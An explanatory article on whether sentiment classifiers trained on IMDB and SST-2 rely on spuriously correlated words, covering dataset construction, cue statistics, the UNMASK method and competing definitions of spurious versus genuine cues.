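# Do sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB and SST-2 rely on words that merely correlate with the label?

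## IMDB, SST-2 and the classifiers trained on them

A sentiment classifier is a program that takes a text and returns the probability that it is positive, meaning that it expresses approval rather than disapproval. Researchers train a model on thousands of texts labelled positive or negative, adjusting its internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with the labels. They have long favoured movie reviews for this because people write many of them and usually attach a score. Two widely used collections are IMDB, which contains long user reviews from the website of that name, and SST-2, which contains sentences and sentence fragments from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes.

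IMDB and SST-2 both contain many words that appear more often in reviews with one label than the other. Training rewards a model for using any of these words that helps it predict the label, whatever the reason it helps. Consider an invented review: "Spielberg tries his hand at horror, and the result is not terrible." It is debatable whether a model should use "terrible", which the writer mentions only to deny, or "not", which expresses no opinion by itself. "Horror" names a genre that perhaps gets worse reviews than most. "Spielberg" names a director whose films may get better ones, though his name is no verdict on this film. Which words a model does use is a separate question, and the answer can be surprising even for plain sentiment words. When Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, edited such words out of reviews while keeping the verdict the same, the model's output hardly changed.

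### The two datasets

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset now called IMDB. It has 50,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive, split equally into a set for training a model and a set for testing it. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so no one had to read the reviews to label them. According to the notes that accompany the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, reviews with a score of 4 or less out of 10 are labelled negative and those with 7 or more are labelled positive.

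IMDB's labelled sets exclude reviews with 5 or 6 stars. This may rule out reviews like the invented one, since a writer whose verdict is "not terrible" might well give 5 stars. The remaining reviewers liked or disliked the film a good deal, and probably said so in strong words.

To limit what a model can gain by memorising individual films, Maas and colleagues included no more than 30 reviews of any film and put no film in both the training set and the test set. Learning a title or a character's name along with the usual verdict on that film therefore helps a model very little at test time. But directors make many films and genres cover thousands, so "Spielberg" and "horror" can still correlate with the same label in both sets.

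The labels in SST-2 come from readers. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They started with 10,662 short review excerpts that Pang and Lee had collected in 2005 and split them into 11,855 sentences. They then used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to break the sentences into 215,154 distinct nested phrases, from single words to whole sentences. Three paid annotators rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not sway them. SST-2 is the version of SST with two classes and no neutral items.

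Papers report different sizes for SST-2. Socher and colleagues count 6,920 training sentences, 872 for validation (checks during development) and 1,821 for testing, excluding neutral ones. Most researchers take SST-2 from *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks. That version has 67,349 training items, the figure given in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025). The whole treebank has only 11,855 sentences, so most of the 67,349 must be phrases. *GLUE* mentions only sentence-level labels, which fits the validation and test sets but not the training set. Some papers, including *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), give the size as 215,154, which is the count for the full treebank, including neutral phrases.

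The labelled phrases make a real difference to what a model learns. In *Supplementary Material*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues trained their best network once on whole sentences and once on all the labelled phrases, and its accuracy on positive and negative sentences rose from 79.8% to 85.4%. A model trained on phrases can get separate labels for "terrible", "not terrible" and the sentence containing them, whereas an IMDB model gets only one label for the entire review and has to infer which words account for it.

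The labels also differ in that IMDB's reflect how the reviewer felt about the film, while SST-2's reflect how readers interpreted the words. These can differ. One excerpt in the treebank reads "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." Rotten Tomatoes had marked it as favourable because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. Socher and colleagues note that most people would call the excerpt negative, and mismatches like this were one of their reasons for collecting new ratings.

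IMDB reviews are also much longer than SST-2 sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava give means of 231 and 19 tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who writes 231 tokens about a film usually gives the verdict several times in different words, so a model could miss one statement of it and still use the others. In 19 tokens, a single word may determine the sentiment. Socher and colleagues observe that methods that ignore word order can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome" or "exhilarating", whereas accuracy on single sentences had stayed at or below 80% for several years before their treebank.

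### From a review to a probability

The simplest classifier in this literature is a logistic regression on a bag of words. "Bag" means that the method throws away word order and keeps only a count for each word in its vocabulary. The IMDB download includes such counts ready-made: the entry "0:7" means that word number 0, which is "the", occurs seven times in that review. Every word in the vocabulary has a weight, a number that training sets, above zero if the word should raise the score and below zero if it should lower it. The model multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results:

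z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a count, each w is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. The sum z is the score, or logit. It can be any number at all, so a last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a positive logit gives a higher one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a positive label, p / (1 − p), so adding 1 to the logit always multiplies those odds by about 2.7. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct labels.

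If training gave "Spielberg" a weight of +0.8, "horror" −0.6, "not" −0.5, "terrible" −2.5 and everything else zero (all made-up values), the invented review would have a logit of −2.8 and a 0.06 probability of being positive. The model would add the weights of "not" and "terrible", making "not terrible" more negative than "terrible" alone. Better weights would not help much, because "not" needs a positive weight to make "not terrible" milder than "terrible" and a negative weight to make "not good" worse than "good".

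Classifiers that also count pairs of adjacent words can still miss negation. Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences and checked whether classifiers reversed their predictions. Naive Bayes, another counting method, did so for only four of the 21 sentences (19%), even when it counted word pairs.

The curve is nearly flat towards either end, so a word there can change the logit a fair amount while barely changing the probability. This matters for reading almost any experiment on these models. "Spielberg", for example, has a weight of 0.8. Deleting it from the invented review lowers the logit from −2.8 to −3.6, and the probability from 0.06 to 0.03. Deleting it from a review whose other words cancel out to zero lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.50.

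BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018, takes word order into account. It is first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of general English. To classify a review, it splits the text into tokens, puts a special marker at the front and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from all the others, in proportions computed anew for each text. By the last layer, the vector for "terrible" can be quite different depending on whether "not" stands in front of it.

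The marker's final vector then goes into a classification layer (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021, *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*). This layer works much like the logistic regression above, but its inputs are the numbers in the vector instead of word counts. It usually returns two logits, one for each label, and the formula for p applies with z as the difference between them. Fine-tuning trains the whole network a little further on labelled reviews.

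The effect of "Spielberg" on a fine-tuned BERT's output depends on the rest of the review, so researchers can't look it up as a single weight. They have to find it by experiment, for instance by swapping the name and comparing the outputs.

An output of 0.99 from BERT shows how strongly the network leans to one side, but such predictions may be wrong more often than once in a hundred. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) notes that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. It explains calibration with a medical example: among all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of a disease, about 70% have it.

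### Shortcuts and held-out accuracy

Reliance on words like "Spielberg" is usually called shortcut learning, after a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training set but fails when an association there no longer holds. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier trained on data where "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive reviews. The classifier predicts "positive" for a sentence that calls him a great spinner of a yarn but complains that he failed to deliver this time. The sentence also contains "great", so the mistake alone does not prove that the name caused it.

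A classifier that relies on words that merely correlate with the label can still do well on the standard test, which measures accuracy on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. This in-distribution accuracy can reveal that a model has only memorized its training examples, but it can't reveal this kind of shortcut, because splitting a collection in two leaves the same associations in both parts. If seven in ten of the training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, roughly seven in ten of the test reviews that mention him will be too, so a rule that uses his name will help on both.

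The errors that such a rule does cause would be hard to see in the overall accuracy. Suppose 250 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews mention Spielberg, and his name tips the prediction the wrong way in one out of ten of them. That would cause 25 errors and lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. An effect this small would be even harder to detect on SST-2. The test labels in GLUE are not public, so researchers often report results on the 872 validation sentences instead, as *EmbBERT* (2025) does. At an accuracy around 90%, the sampling error on 872 sentences is about one percentage point.

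Out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on texts from a different source than the training data, is more informative. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on IMDB in a single training run and measured 92.07% accuracy on IMDB itself, 91.41% on Yelp's business reviews, 87.84% on SST-2 and 78.95% on TweetEval, a collection of tweets. A shortcut could cause a drop like the one on tweets, but a drop would also be expected without one, because the tweets are short, full of slang and labelled by other people under different rules.

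The good result on Yelp doesn't rule out reliance on such words either. Restaurant reviews hardly ever mention Spielberg, so a model that relied on his name could still classify them correctly. Testing for this reliance requires texts in which his name doesn't predict the label, such as harsh reviews of his films or copies of one review that differ only in the director's name.

### Why most of the evidence concerns BERT

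Recent papers often use these datasets as a quick check on methods that have little to do with movies. In 2025, *ElaLoRA* used SST-2 to test a more efficient way of fine-tuning, *EmbBERT* used it to test a model that fits in under 2 MB of memory, and *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* used it to estimate how much individual training examples are worth. In 2026, Chatterjee and Barber tried their calibration measure on sentiment predictions for Amazon and Yelp reviews.

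Most research on which words sentiment models use studies BERT, the closely related RoBERTa and other models of about that size. These models take little enough compute that a researcher can train a dozen versions, planting an association in some and removing it from others. Researchers can also check new results against earlier findings on the same models. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, chose BERT and RoBERTa because Wu and colleagues had established in 2022 which spurious features each exploits.

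A researcher who fine-tunes BERT on IMDB has every labelled example and can compare the model's behaviour with the associations between words and labels in those examples. BERT's earlier training on general text complicates this comparison somewhat, since that text also included Spielberg's name. The comparison mostly doesn't work for a large chat model, which can label a review without any fine-tuning on IMDB. If such a model does rely on "Spielberg", the source of that reliance would be very hard to trace because the rest of its training text mentions him so often.

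## How strongly words are associated with the labels

"Terrible" appears in a larger share of negative reviews than of positive ones. An association is any such link in a dataset between a label and a cue (a word or word pattern that could inform a prediction), whatever causes the link. Measuring an association requires only counting, not a trained classifier.

Ravuru and Srivastava measured the association for a pattern that matches an IMDB review if it contains "bad", "worst" or "terrible". Their figures imply roughly these counts for 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews:

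| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Match the pattern | 487 | 162 |
| Don't match | 513 | 838 |

A cue's coverage is the share of texts with the label that contain the cue, here 487 of 1,000 negative reviews, or 0.487. Its precision is the share of texts containing the cue that have the label, here 487 of 649, or 0.75. The odds ratio is the odds that a negative review contains the cue (487 to 513, or 0.95) divided by the odds that a positive review does (162 to 838, or 0.19). This gives about 4.9, and Ravuru and Srivastava report 4.88. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

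Negative reviews are about 3 times as likely as positive ones to match the pattern (487 matches against 162), although the odds ratio is 4.9. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of likelihoods only for rare cues. The weakness of precision is that it depends on the mix of labels. On a website where nine in ten reviews were positive, this pattern's precision would fall to 0.25, but its coverage and odds ratio would stay the same.

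A rule that labeled every matching review negative and every other review positive would classify 1,325 of these 2,000 reviews correctly, or 66%. That is far below the 92% that BERT reaches on IMDB, but high for a rule that uses only three words.

### How UNMASK finds its patterns

A researcher who picks the words by hand will only test the cues that come to mind. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, uses a language model to find the cues instead. Ravuru and Srivastava drew 5,000 examples from each training set and showed them to OpenAI's GPT-4o in batches of 40, without the labels. They asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch that recur in it and are not essential to the task. For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. They could then run that line on all 5,000 examples and get the same answer every time, which they could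 not expect from a description such as "hyperbolic adjectives".

Because code from a language model often contains mistakes, a second model, Qwen3-32B, compared each expression with its description and with its results on the original batch. GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones, for up to two rounds. The pipeline also merged near-duplicates, first by comparing their descriptions and later by checking whether they matched mostly the same texts. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs and one of the paper's main tests, 172 of the 625 patterns GPT-4o proposed remained after these steps.

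Ravuru and Srivastava used the labels only at this point. They set aside 30% of the examples and used Fisher's exact test on the other 70% to test every remaining pattern against every label. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Suppose a phrase occurs in five texts, all negative, in a dataset where 43% of texts are negative. If the phrase were unrelated to the label, the probability of this would be about 0.43⁵, or 1.5%.

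Among several hundred patterns unrelated to the label, a few would have p-values as low as 1.5% by luck. UNMASK corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank. It accepts the pattern with that p-value and all those ranked before it. This should keep the share of flukes among the accepted patterns to about 5% on average. UNMASK also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

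UNMASK retests the patterns that pass on the 30% of examples set aside earlier, using the same requirements, because a pattern may have looked strong in the first round partly by luck. It then scores the patterns that pass both rounds, giving equal weight to coverage, precision and the logarithm of the odds ratio. Where several patterns tend to occur in the same texts, it keeps only the best one, and it returns the top ten overall. The published scores are consistent with a ranking that reuses the figures from the held-out examples. If so, luck on those examples also helps a pattern reach the top ten.

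### The patterns in IMDB and SST-2

The table gives about half of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava list. The last column shows how many held-out texts with the associated label match each pattern, followed by how many with the other label do. These counts are reconstructed from the published figures. All ten IMDB rows are consistent with a held-out set of 753 negative and 748 positive reviews. The ten SST-2 rows are consistent with 650 negative and 851 positive texts, although the paper describes its samples as balanced.

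| Dataset | Words in the pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Precision | Coverage | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | stupid, crap, sucks, terrible | Negative | 6.67 | 0.84 | 0.230 | 173 / 32 |
| IMDB | bad, worst, terrible | Negative | 4.88 | 0.75 | 0.487 | 367 / 122 |
| IMDB | laughable, stupid, crap | Negative | 5.54 | 0.84 | 0.096 | 72 / 14 |
| IMDB | awesome, brilliant, perfect and seven more | Positive | 4.28 | 0.75 | 0.396 | 296 / 100 |
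| IMDB | superb, excellent, wonderful | Positive | 5.26 | 0.82 | 0.179 | 134 / 30 |
| IMDB | favorite(s), with a "negation" | Positive | 5.67 | 0.84 | 0.064 | 48 / 9 |
| SST-2 | "not enough", "too much" and four more phrases | Negative | 14.51 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 5 / 0 |
| SST-2 | awful, horrible, terrible and three more | Negative | 4.62 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 7 / 2 |
| SST-2 | best, terrific, perfect and three more | Positive | 4.93 | 0.86 | 0.022 | 19 / 3 |
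| SST-2 | great, excellent, fine and two more | Positive | 3.90 | 0.83 | 0.029 | 25 / 5 |
| SST-2 | unique, spectacular, great, fascinating | Positive | 2.89 | 0.79 | 0.031 | 26 / 7 |

Nearly all of these are sentiment words, meaning words that ordinarily express approval or disapproval. This is a little odd, because the prompt was meant to elicit patterns that are not essential to the task. The statistical tests could not correct for this because they measure whether a pattern is associated with a label, and words of praise and blame are associated with labels more reliably than most words.

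The ten patterns for each dataset overlap considerably, so each list amounts to fewer than ten separate findings. "Amazing" is in four of the six positive IMDB patterns, and "great" is in three of the SST-2 patterns.

### Small counts on SST-2

Ravuru and Srivastava report similar mean odds ratios for the IMDB patterns (5.14) and the SST-2 patterns (4.94). But each SST-2 pattern covers only 0.8% to 3.1% of the texts, mostly because such short texts are less likely to contain any of the listed words.

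The odds ratio of 14.51 for "not enough" and similar phrases is based on five texts. No positive text contains any of these phrases, so the plain calculation would divide by zero. The usual remedy, adding 0.5 to every count in the table, gives exactly 14.51. If a single positive text had contained one of the phrases, the odds ratio would have been 6.6. These phrases also distort the mean, which would be 3.9 without them.

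The confidence interval is much wider for the SST-2 words than for the IMDB words. For "bad", "worst" and "terrible" on IMDB, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from 3.8 to 6.2. For "awful", "horrible" and the other words in that SST-2 pattern, it runs from about 1, which means no association, to about 22. "Awful" is surely more common in negative reviews, but these nine texts are too few to estimate precisely how much more common.

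Another SST-2 pattern, "worst", "cheap" and "lazy", has exactly the same statistics as the "awful" pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava say this is because both match the same held-out texts. However, the two lists share no words, so each of the nine texts would have to contain a word from both. It seems more likely that each pattern matches a different set of nine texts, seven of them negative, which could easily happen by chance with counts this small.

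For these counts, Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.015 for the "not enough" pattern and 0.045 for the "awful" pattern without any correction, but the paper lists the same two numbers as values after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Both patterns had already passed a corrected test on the other 70% of the examples, so they are probably not due to chance, but the second test was weaker than the tables suggest.

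"Not enough" ranks first on SST-2 although it appears in only five texts, because it has the highest odds ratio and perfect precision, which make up two thirds of the score. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) discusses the general difficulty of ranking rare words. Many earlier researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which is equivalent to ranking them by precision when the labels are balanced. Applied strictly, this method would put words that occur only once at the top, so researchers had to add arbitrary cutoffs for rare words.

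Gardner and colleagues replace this with a single statistic that also takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected with no association. On IMDB, "bad", "worst" and "terrible" score about 11. The "not enough" phrases on SST-2 score about 2.6, though the formula is only approximate for a sample as small as five texts.

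By the same formula, even a weak association can be statistically significant if the word is common enough. Gardner and colleagues' correction for 28,000 different words requires a z of about 5. At that threshold, with two balanced labels, a word that occurs 100 times needs a precision of 75%, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. In a big enough dataset, many ordinary words will pass. When Gardner and colleagues tried the test on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, the words that stood out included "for", "to" and "near".

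### What the expressions actually match

The descriptions in UNMASK's lists don't always fit the code. The clearest case is the IMDB pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava describe as "favorite" or "favorites" with a negation. Its expression matches one of those two words and then "not", "no", "terrible", "worst" or "bad", but it matches these last five even inside other words, so "know", "now" and "another" all count as "no". Almost every review of 231 tokens will contain those two letters in a row. The pattern therefore matches, in effect, any review that contains "favorite", which explains why a pattern labelled as negation predicts a positive review.

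A similar flaw affects the pattern for "brilliant", "incredible" and "amazing", which counts "amazingly bad" as praise.

Other expressions match too little. Several split the text at its spaces and compare the pieces with a list of words. Full stops stay attached to the words before them, so "terrible." does not match "terrible", and neither does "Terrible" with a capital letter. The prompt told GPT-4o to split texts this way when looking for whole words. One list contains "disappoint", probably to catch "disappointing" and "disappointed", but the expression matches neither.

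The expression for "bad", "worst" and "terrible" handles punctuation properly and allows for some negation. It skips any review that contains "not bad", "not that bad" or "not terrible", including the invented review of Spielberg's horror film. However, it does so even if another sentence in the review calls the acting terrible, and it still counts "not a bad film" as a match. Some of the 122 positive reviews that match presumably contain phrases like that, and others may mention "bad guys".

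Errors like these make the coverage figures unreliable, often too low, but they don't cast doubt on the association between "terrible" and negative reviews. They matter more when UNMASK later uses the same expressions to check whether an edit has removed a cue. A review that still ends in "terrible." can pass that check for some of the patterns.

### Names, ratings and running times

UNMASK's IMDB list contains no names, but names in IMDB reviews are strongly associated with the labels. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, found these associations with a different method, which uses a grammar trained on unlabelled sentences from the reviews. The grammar learns which words and phrases fill similar places in a sentence, and it grouped most names under one symbol and ratings under another.

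They then ranked the phrases by mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing whether a phrase is present reduces uncertainty about the label. Like the z-statistic, it is higher for cues that are both frequent and precise. Finally, they pooled the top phrases that shared a symbol and a majority label.

| Cue | Examples | Reviews | Share with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
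| Names, negative | Ed Wood, Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll | 174 | 95.5% |
| Names, positive | Walter Matthau, Jon Voight, James Stewart | 751 | 88.6% |
| Ratings, negative | 4/10, 3/10, 1/10 | 429 | 96.8% |
| Ratings, positive | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10 | 486 | 98.8% |
| Lengths of time, negative | 30 minutes, 90 minutes, 2 hours | 1,412 | 76.7% |

The ratings are the least surprising, since the label comes from the reviewer's star rating and some people also type their score into the review. They include letter grades and phrases such as "my vote is eight". The names are more striking because the negative ones have an estimated odds ratio of about 21, three times the ratio for "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible". The estimate is the precision divided by one minus the precision, which is close to the odds ratio for a rare cue in balanced data.

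This comparison somewhat overstates how strongly the names are associated with the labels. Friedman and colleagues grouped the names as negative or positive by their majority label, then calculated the shares on the same training reviews. An actor with a handful of mostly bad reviews could land in the negative group by luck and raise its precision. UNMASK's figures come from held-out texts, which is a fairer test. Still, luck can hardly explain all of a 95.5% share over 174 reviews, since every phrase in the group had to rank highly for mutual information.

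UNMASK was very unlikely to find these names, because it looks for patterns that recur within a batch of 40 texts. The names as a group are mentioned 174 times in the 25,000 training reviews, or about once every three or four batches. Lengths of time should appear about twice per batch, so UNMASK was more likely to find them. The absence of "Seagal" from its list is therefore only weak evidence of how strongly his name is associated with the label.

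### What the counts leave open

A high odds ratio can have different causes. People write "superb" because they liked the film. "Seagal" may be associated with negative reviews because many reviewers dislike his films, and "90 minutes" because people who are bored notice the time. A careful reader would give these cues different weight, but the two-by-two tables do not distinguish between them. Gardner and colleagues argue that even the link between "amazing" and positive labels reflects how people tend to write reviews, and that a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

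The counts also depend only on the data, not on which classifier is trained on it. They describe each cue separately, whereas a classifier can use the whole review. A review that pans a Seagal film probably also contains "terrible", "stupid" or "worst". A model that gives those words enough weight can get the label right while ignoring his name, and a model that also treats his name as a sign of a negative review will usually make the same prediction.

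## What separates a spurious cue from a genuine one

Most researchers would call Steven Seagal's name a spurious cue in a film review, because it is associated with the label but doesn't help to determine it. Someone who knows that Seagal is in the film still has to read the review to find out whether the writer liked it. "Terrible" would be a genuine cue because it does help, other things equal, and someone who reads that the film is terrible usually knows the writer's opinion already. Researchers agree much less about what it takes to determine a label, and their definitions give different answers for some ordinary words. Six cues illustrate most of the disagreement: "Spielberg", "horror", "not", "love", "terrible" and "8/10".

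### Replacing one word

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call the link between a word and a label genuine if one would expect the word, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in a sentence's label. This definition rests on human judgement, but it suggests testing whether the correct label changes when only that word is replaced. Replacing "terrible" with "superb" usually changes the label, while replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name doesn't.

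By this test, "horror" is spurious when it names a genre, but not when a reviewer recalls the horror of sitting through the film. "8/10" is genuine because a reader who saw "2/10" instead would expect the opposite verdict. It is hard to say whether the overall link between "not" and negative reviews is genuine, because "not" helps determine the label of both "not terrible" and "not good", but in opposite directions.

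Wang and Culotta wanted a program that could separate genuine words from spurious ones. They used Pang and Lee's 10,662 review excerpts, which they call IMDB, although SST was built from the same excerpts. They trained a bag-of-words logistic regression and extracted the 366 words with the largest weights, positive or negative. "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure". Two annotators then labelled some of these words, 174 as genuine and 90 as spurious.

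The program imitates the replacement test by searching for suitable pairs among existing sentences. For each sentence containing a word, it takes the five words on either side, turns them into a vector with BERT, and finds the most similar context around a different word. It then averages the difference in labels:

τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

Here s is one of the N sentences containing the word, s* is its match, and a label y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The result estimates the word's average treatment effect, a term from medical statistics for the average difference a treatment makes. In one pair, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and "it's rare to see a movie that" was negative, which is evidence that "refreshing" is a genuine cue. In another pair, the director was Spielberg in one sentence and somebody called Kevin in the other, and both sentences were positive.

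This method compares only ten surrounding words, so the labels in a pair may differ because of something further along in either sentence. Many words also have no close match in a dataset this small. Wang and Culotta therefore used τ as one input to a second logistic regression, which classifies words instead of sentences. Its other inputs include the word's original weight and the similarity of its matches. Average similarity mattered more than τ, with a coefficient of 1.3 against 0.8.

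This word classifier correctly ranks a random pair of one genuine and one spurious word about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wang and Culotta trained it on words from Amazon's Kindle reviews instead, the figure was 74%. This is good enough to help a researcher who has hundreds of words to check, but the classifier makes too many mistakes to settle whether any particular word is spurious. After the Kindle training, for example, it ranked "intelligent" among the five most spurious words in movie reviews.

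Wang and Culotta also removed words from the original sentiment model, starting with those that the word classifier rated most likely to be spurious. Performance rose by up to 20% on sentences where such a word points to the wrong label, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg, and fell by about 20% on sentences where it points to the right one. The second group was larger, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined. This simple model had evidently relied on the spurious words, which helped it more than they hurt it on typical data.

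### The case against every single word

Gardner and colleagues think that "terrible" is as spurious as "Spielberg". They start from the premise that understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which is largely uninformative by itself. Any word can turn up in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence. They conclude that in a task that really tests understanding, which they call a competency problem, no single word should carry information about the label. With two labels, this means

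p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every word xᵢ. Any association between a single word and a label is a departure from this ideal, and they call all such associations spurious.

Researchers who call "amazing" a spurious cue accept that a program for sorting reviews would do well to use it. But they want to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, and the word doesn't help them test that, because a machine can use it without understanding anything else in the review. A critic could reply that most people want a sentiment classifier for sorting reviews.

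To explain how associations get into a dataset, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who draws texts from an ideal, balanced collection. Whenever a text combines a certain word with a certain label, the person throws it away with probability r and draws another. Of the texts containing the word, all those with the favoured label survive, but only a share 1 − r of the others do. The favoured label's share is therefore

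p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (2 − r)

The IMDB pattern for "bad", "worst" and "terrible" has a precision of 0.75, as if someone had discarded two thirds of the positive reviews that contained one of these words. That share is r. Nobody actually discarded reviews, and Gardner and colleagues use the idea only as a rough model of the outcome. Their z-statistic tests whether r is zero, and collecting more reviews in the same way does not reduce r.

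These associations are also hard to remove by editing. Gardner and colleagues examined IMDB reviews that researchers had edited slightly to reverse the sentiment, and found that words were about as strongly associated with the labels as in the originals. According to their analysis, edits remove associations only if they change the label about half the time, and these edits always changed it. An editor who makes a negative review positive presumably replaces "terrible" with a word like "great", which recreates the usual association. In a dataset of yes/no questions, where edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, most associations disappeared.

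Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is not enough to prevent shortcuts. They give a toy training set of four texts in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Someone could balance the pairs too, and then the triples, but a dataset balanced for all combinations up to the length of its longest text would leave a model nothing to learn.

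They also doubt that balancing is desirable. Writers leave a lot unsaid, so readers need default assumptions, and a reader who knows only that a review contains "amazing" should guess that it is positive. That association is knowledge about how people talk. But this argument also partly justifies relying on "Spielberg". If his films really do get better reviews than most, then someone who knows only that a review mentions him should also guess that it is positive. It seems wrong, though, to keep using the name after reading the rest of the review.

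### Informative words that don't affect the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a word "spurious". A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of a label. The label is invariant to the word if replacing the word would never change the label. He shows with a toy example about food that either property can hold without the other.

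Each sentence in the example has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". Only the verb and the adjective affect the sentiment. However, these reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, by an amount α:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the word "pizza" is quite informative about sentiment. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in any of these sentences doesn't change its sentiment. The same is true of words like "Spielberg" and "horror", which can be replaced without changing the sentiment.

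For the opposite case, suppose a positive sentence says either "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one says either "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If all four are equally common, half the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". Neither word predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues' test would pass both words, even though no one could classify these sentences without them.

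Real reviewers don't use the four forms equally often. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences without a negation, and β₋ the same share for negative sentences. With made-up values of 0.95 and 0.8, people would write "wasn't delicious" four times as often as "wasn't disappointing". 83% of the sentences with "delicious" would be positive, and 80% of those with "wasn't" would be negative. So "not" can become associated with negative reviews merely because people like to soften their criticism. Eisenstein points out that one of the two words must be informative unless both shares are exactly one half. He thinks Gardner and colleagues were therefore wrong to trace these associations to bias in the people who produce the data.

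Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that are informative about the label even though the label is invariant to them, partly because these associations are fragile. The value of α could easily differ in another town, and Spielberg could make a bad film, but "delicious" is unlikely to become an insult. However, no statistic can reveal which words the label is invariant to. Somebody has to decide this from knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein argues that no useful definition of spuriousness can avoid this judgment.

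Eisenstein's approach also depends on what the label represents. We can naturally think of the text as causing an SST-2 label, but an IMDB label records the reviewer's star rating. Deleting "8/10" or "terrible" from the review would not change that rating, so, taken literally, the IMDB label is invariant to every word in the dataset. Eisenstein mentions this ambiguity about the direction of causation but leaves it for later work. The simplest solution is to define the correct label of an edited review as the verdict a reader would draw from it, so that both "8/10" and "terrible" affect the label.

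### Necessary and sufficient words

Eisenstein's distinction puts "not" in the same category as "terrible", although "not" expresses no opinion. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, can say more about the difference because they use two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label would change if a different word that fits the context replaced it.
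- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

PN and PS both depend on the rest of the text, so an overall figure requires averaging over many texts. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS. By this definition every word is at least slightly spurious, since some context can always cancel its effect on the label, but in practice they would accept a word with a high PS as non-spurious. They divide spurious words into irrelevant ones, with a low PN, and necessary ones, with a high PN.

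"Spielberg" is usually irrelevant, with probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PS) both near zero, though there are exceptions, such as a review that calls a film as good as Spielberg's best. "Not" is necessary but not sufficient: removing it from "not terrible" makes the phrase much harsher, but adding it to a positive review has no predictable effect. "8/10" probably has the highest PS of the six, because it would outweigh a lot of criticism elsewhere in the review.

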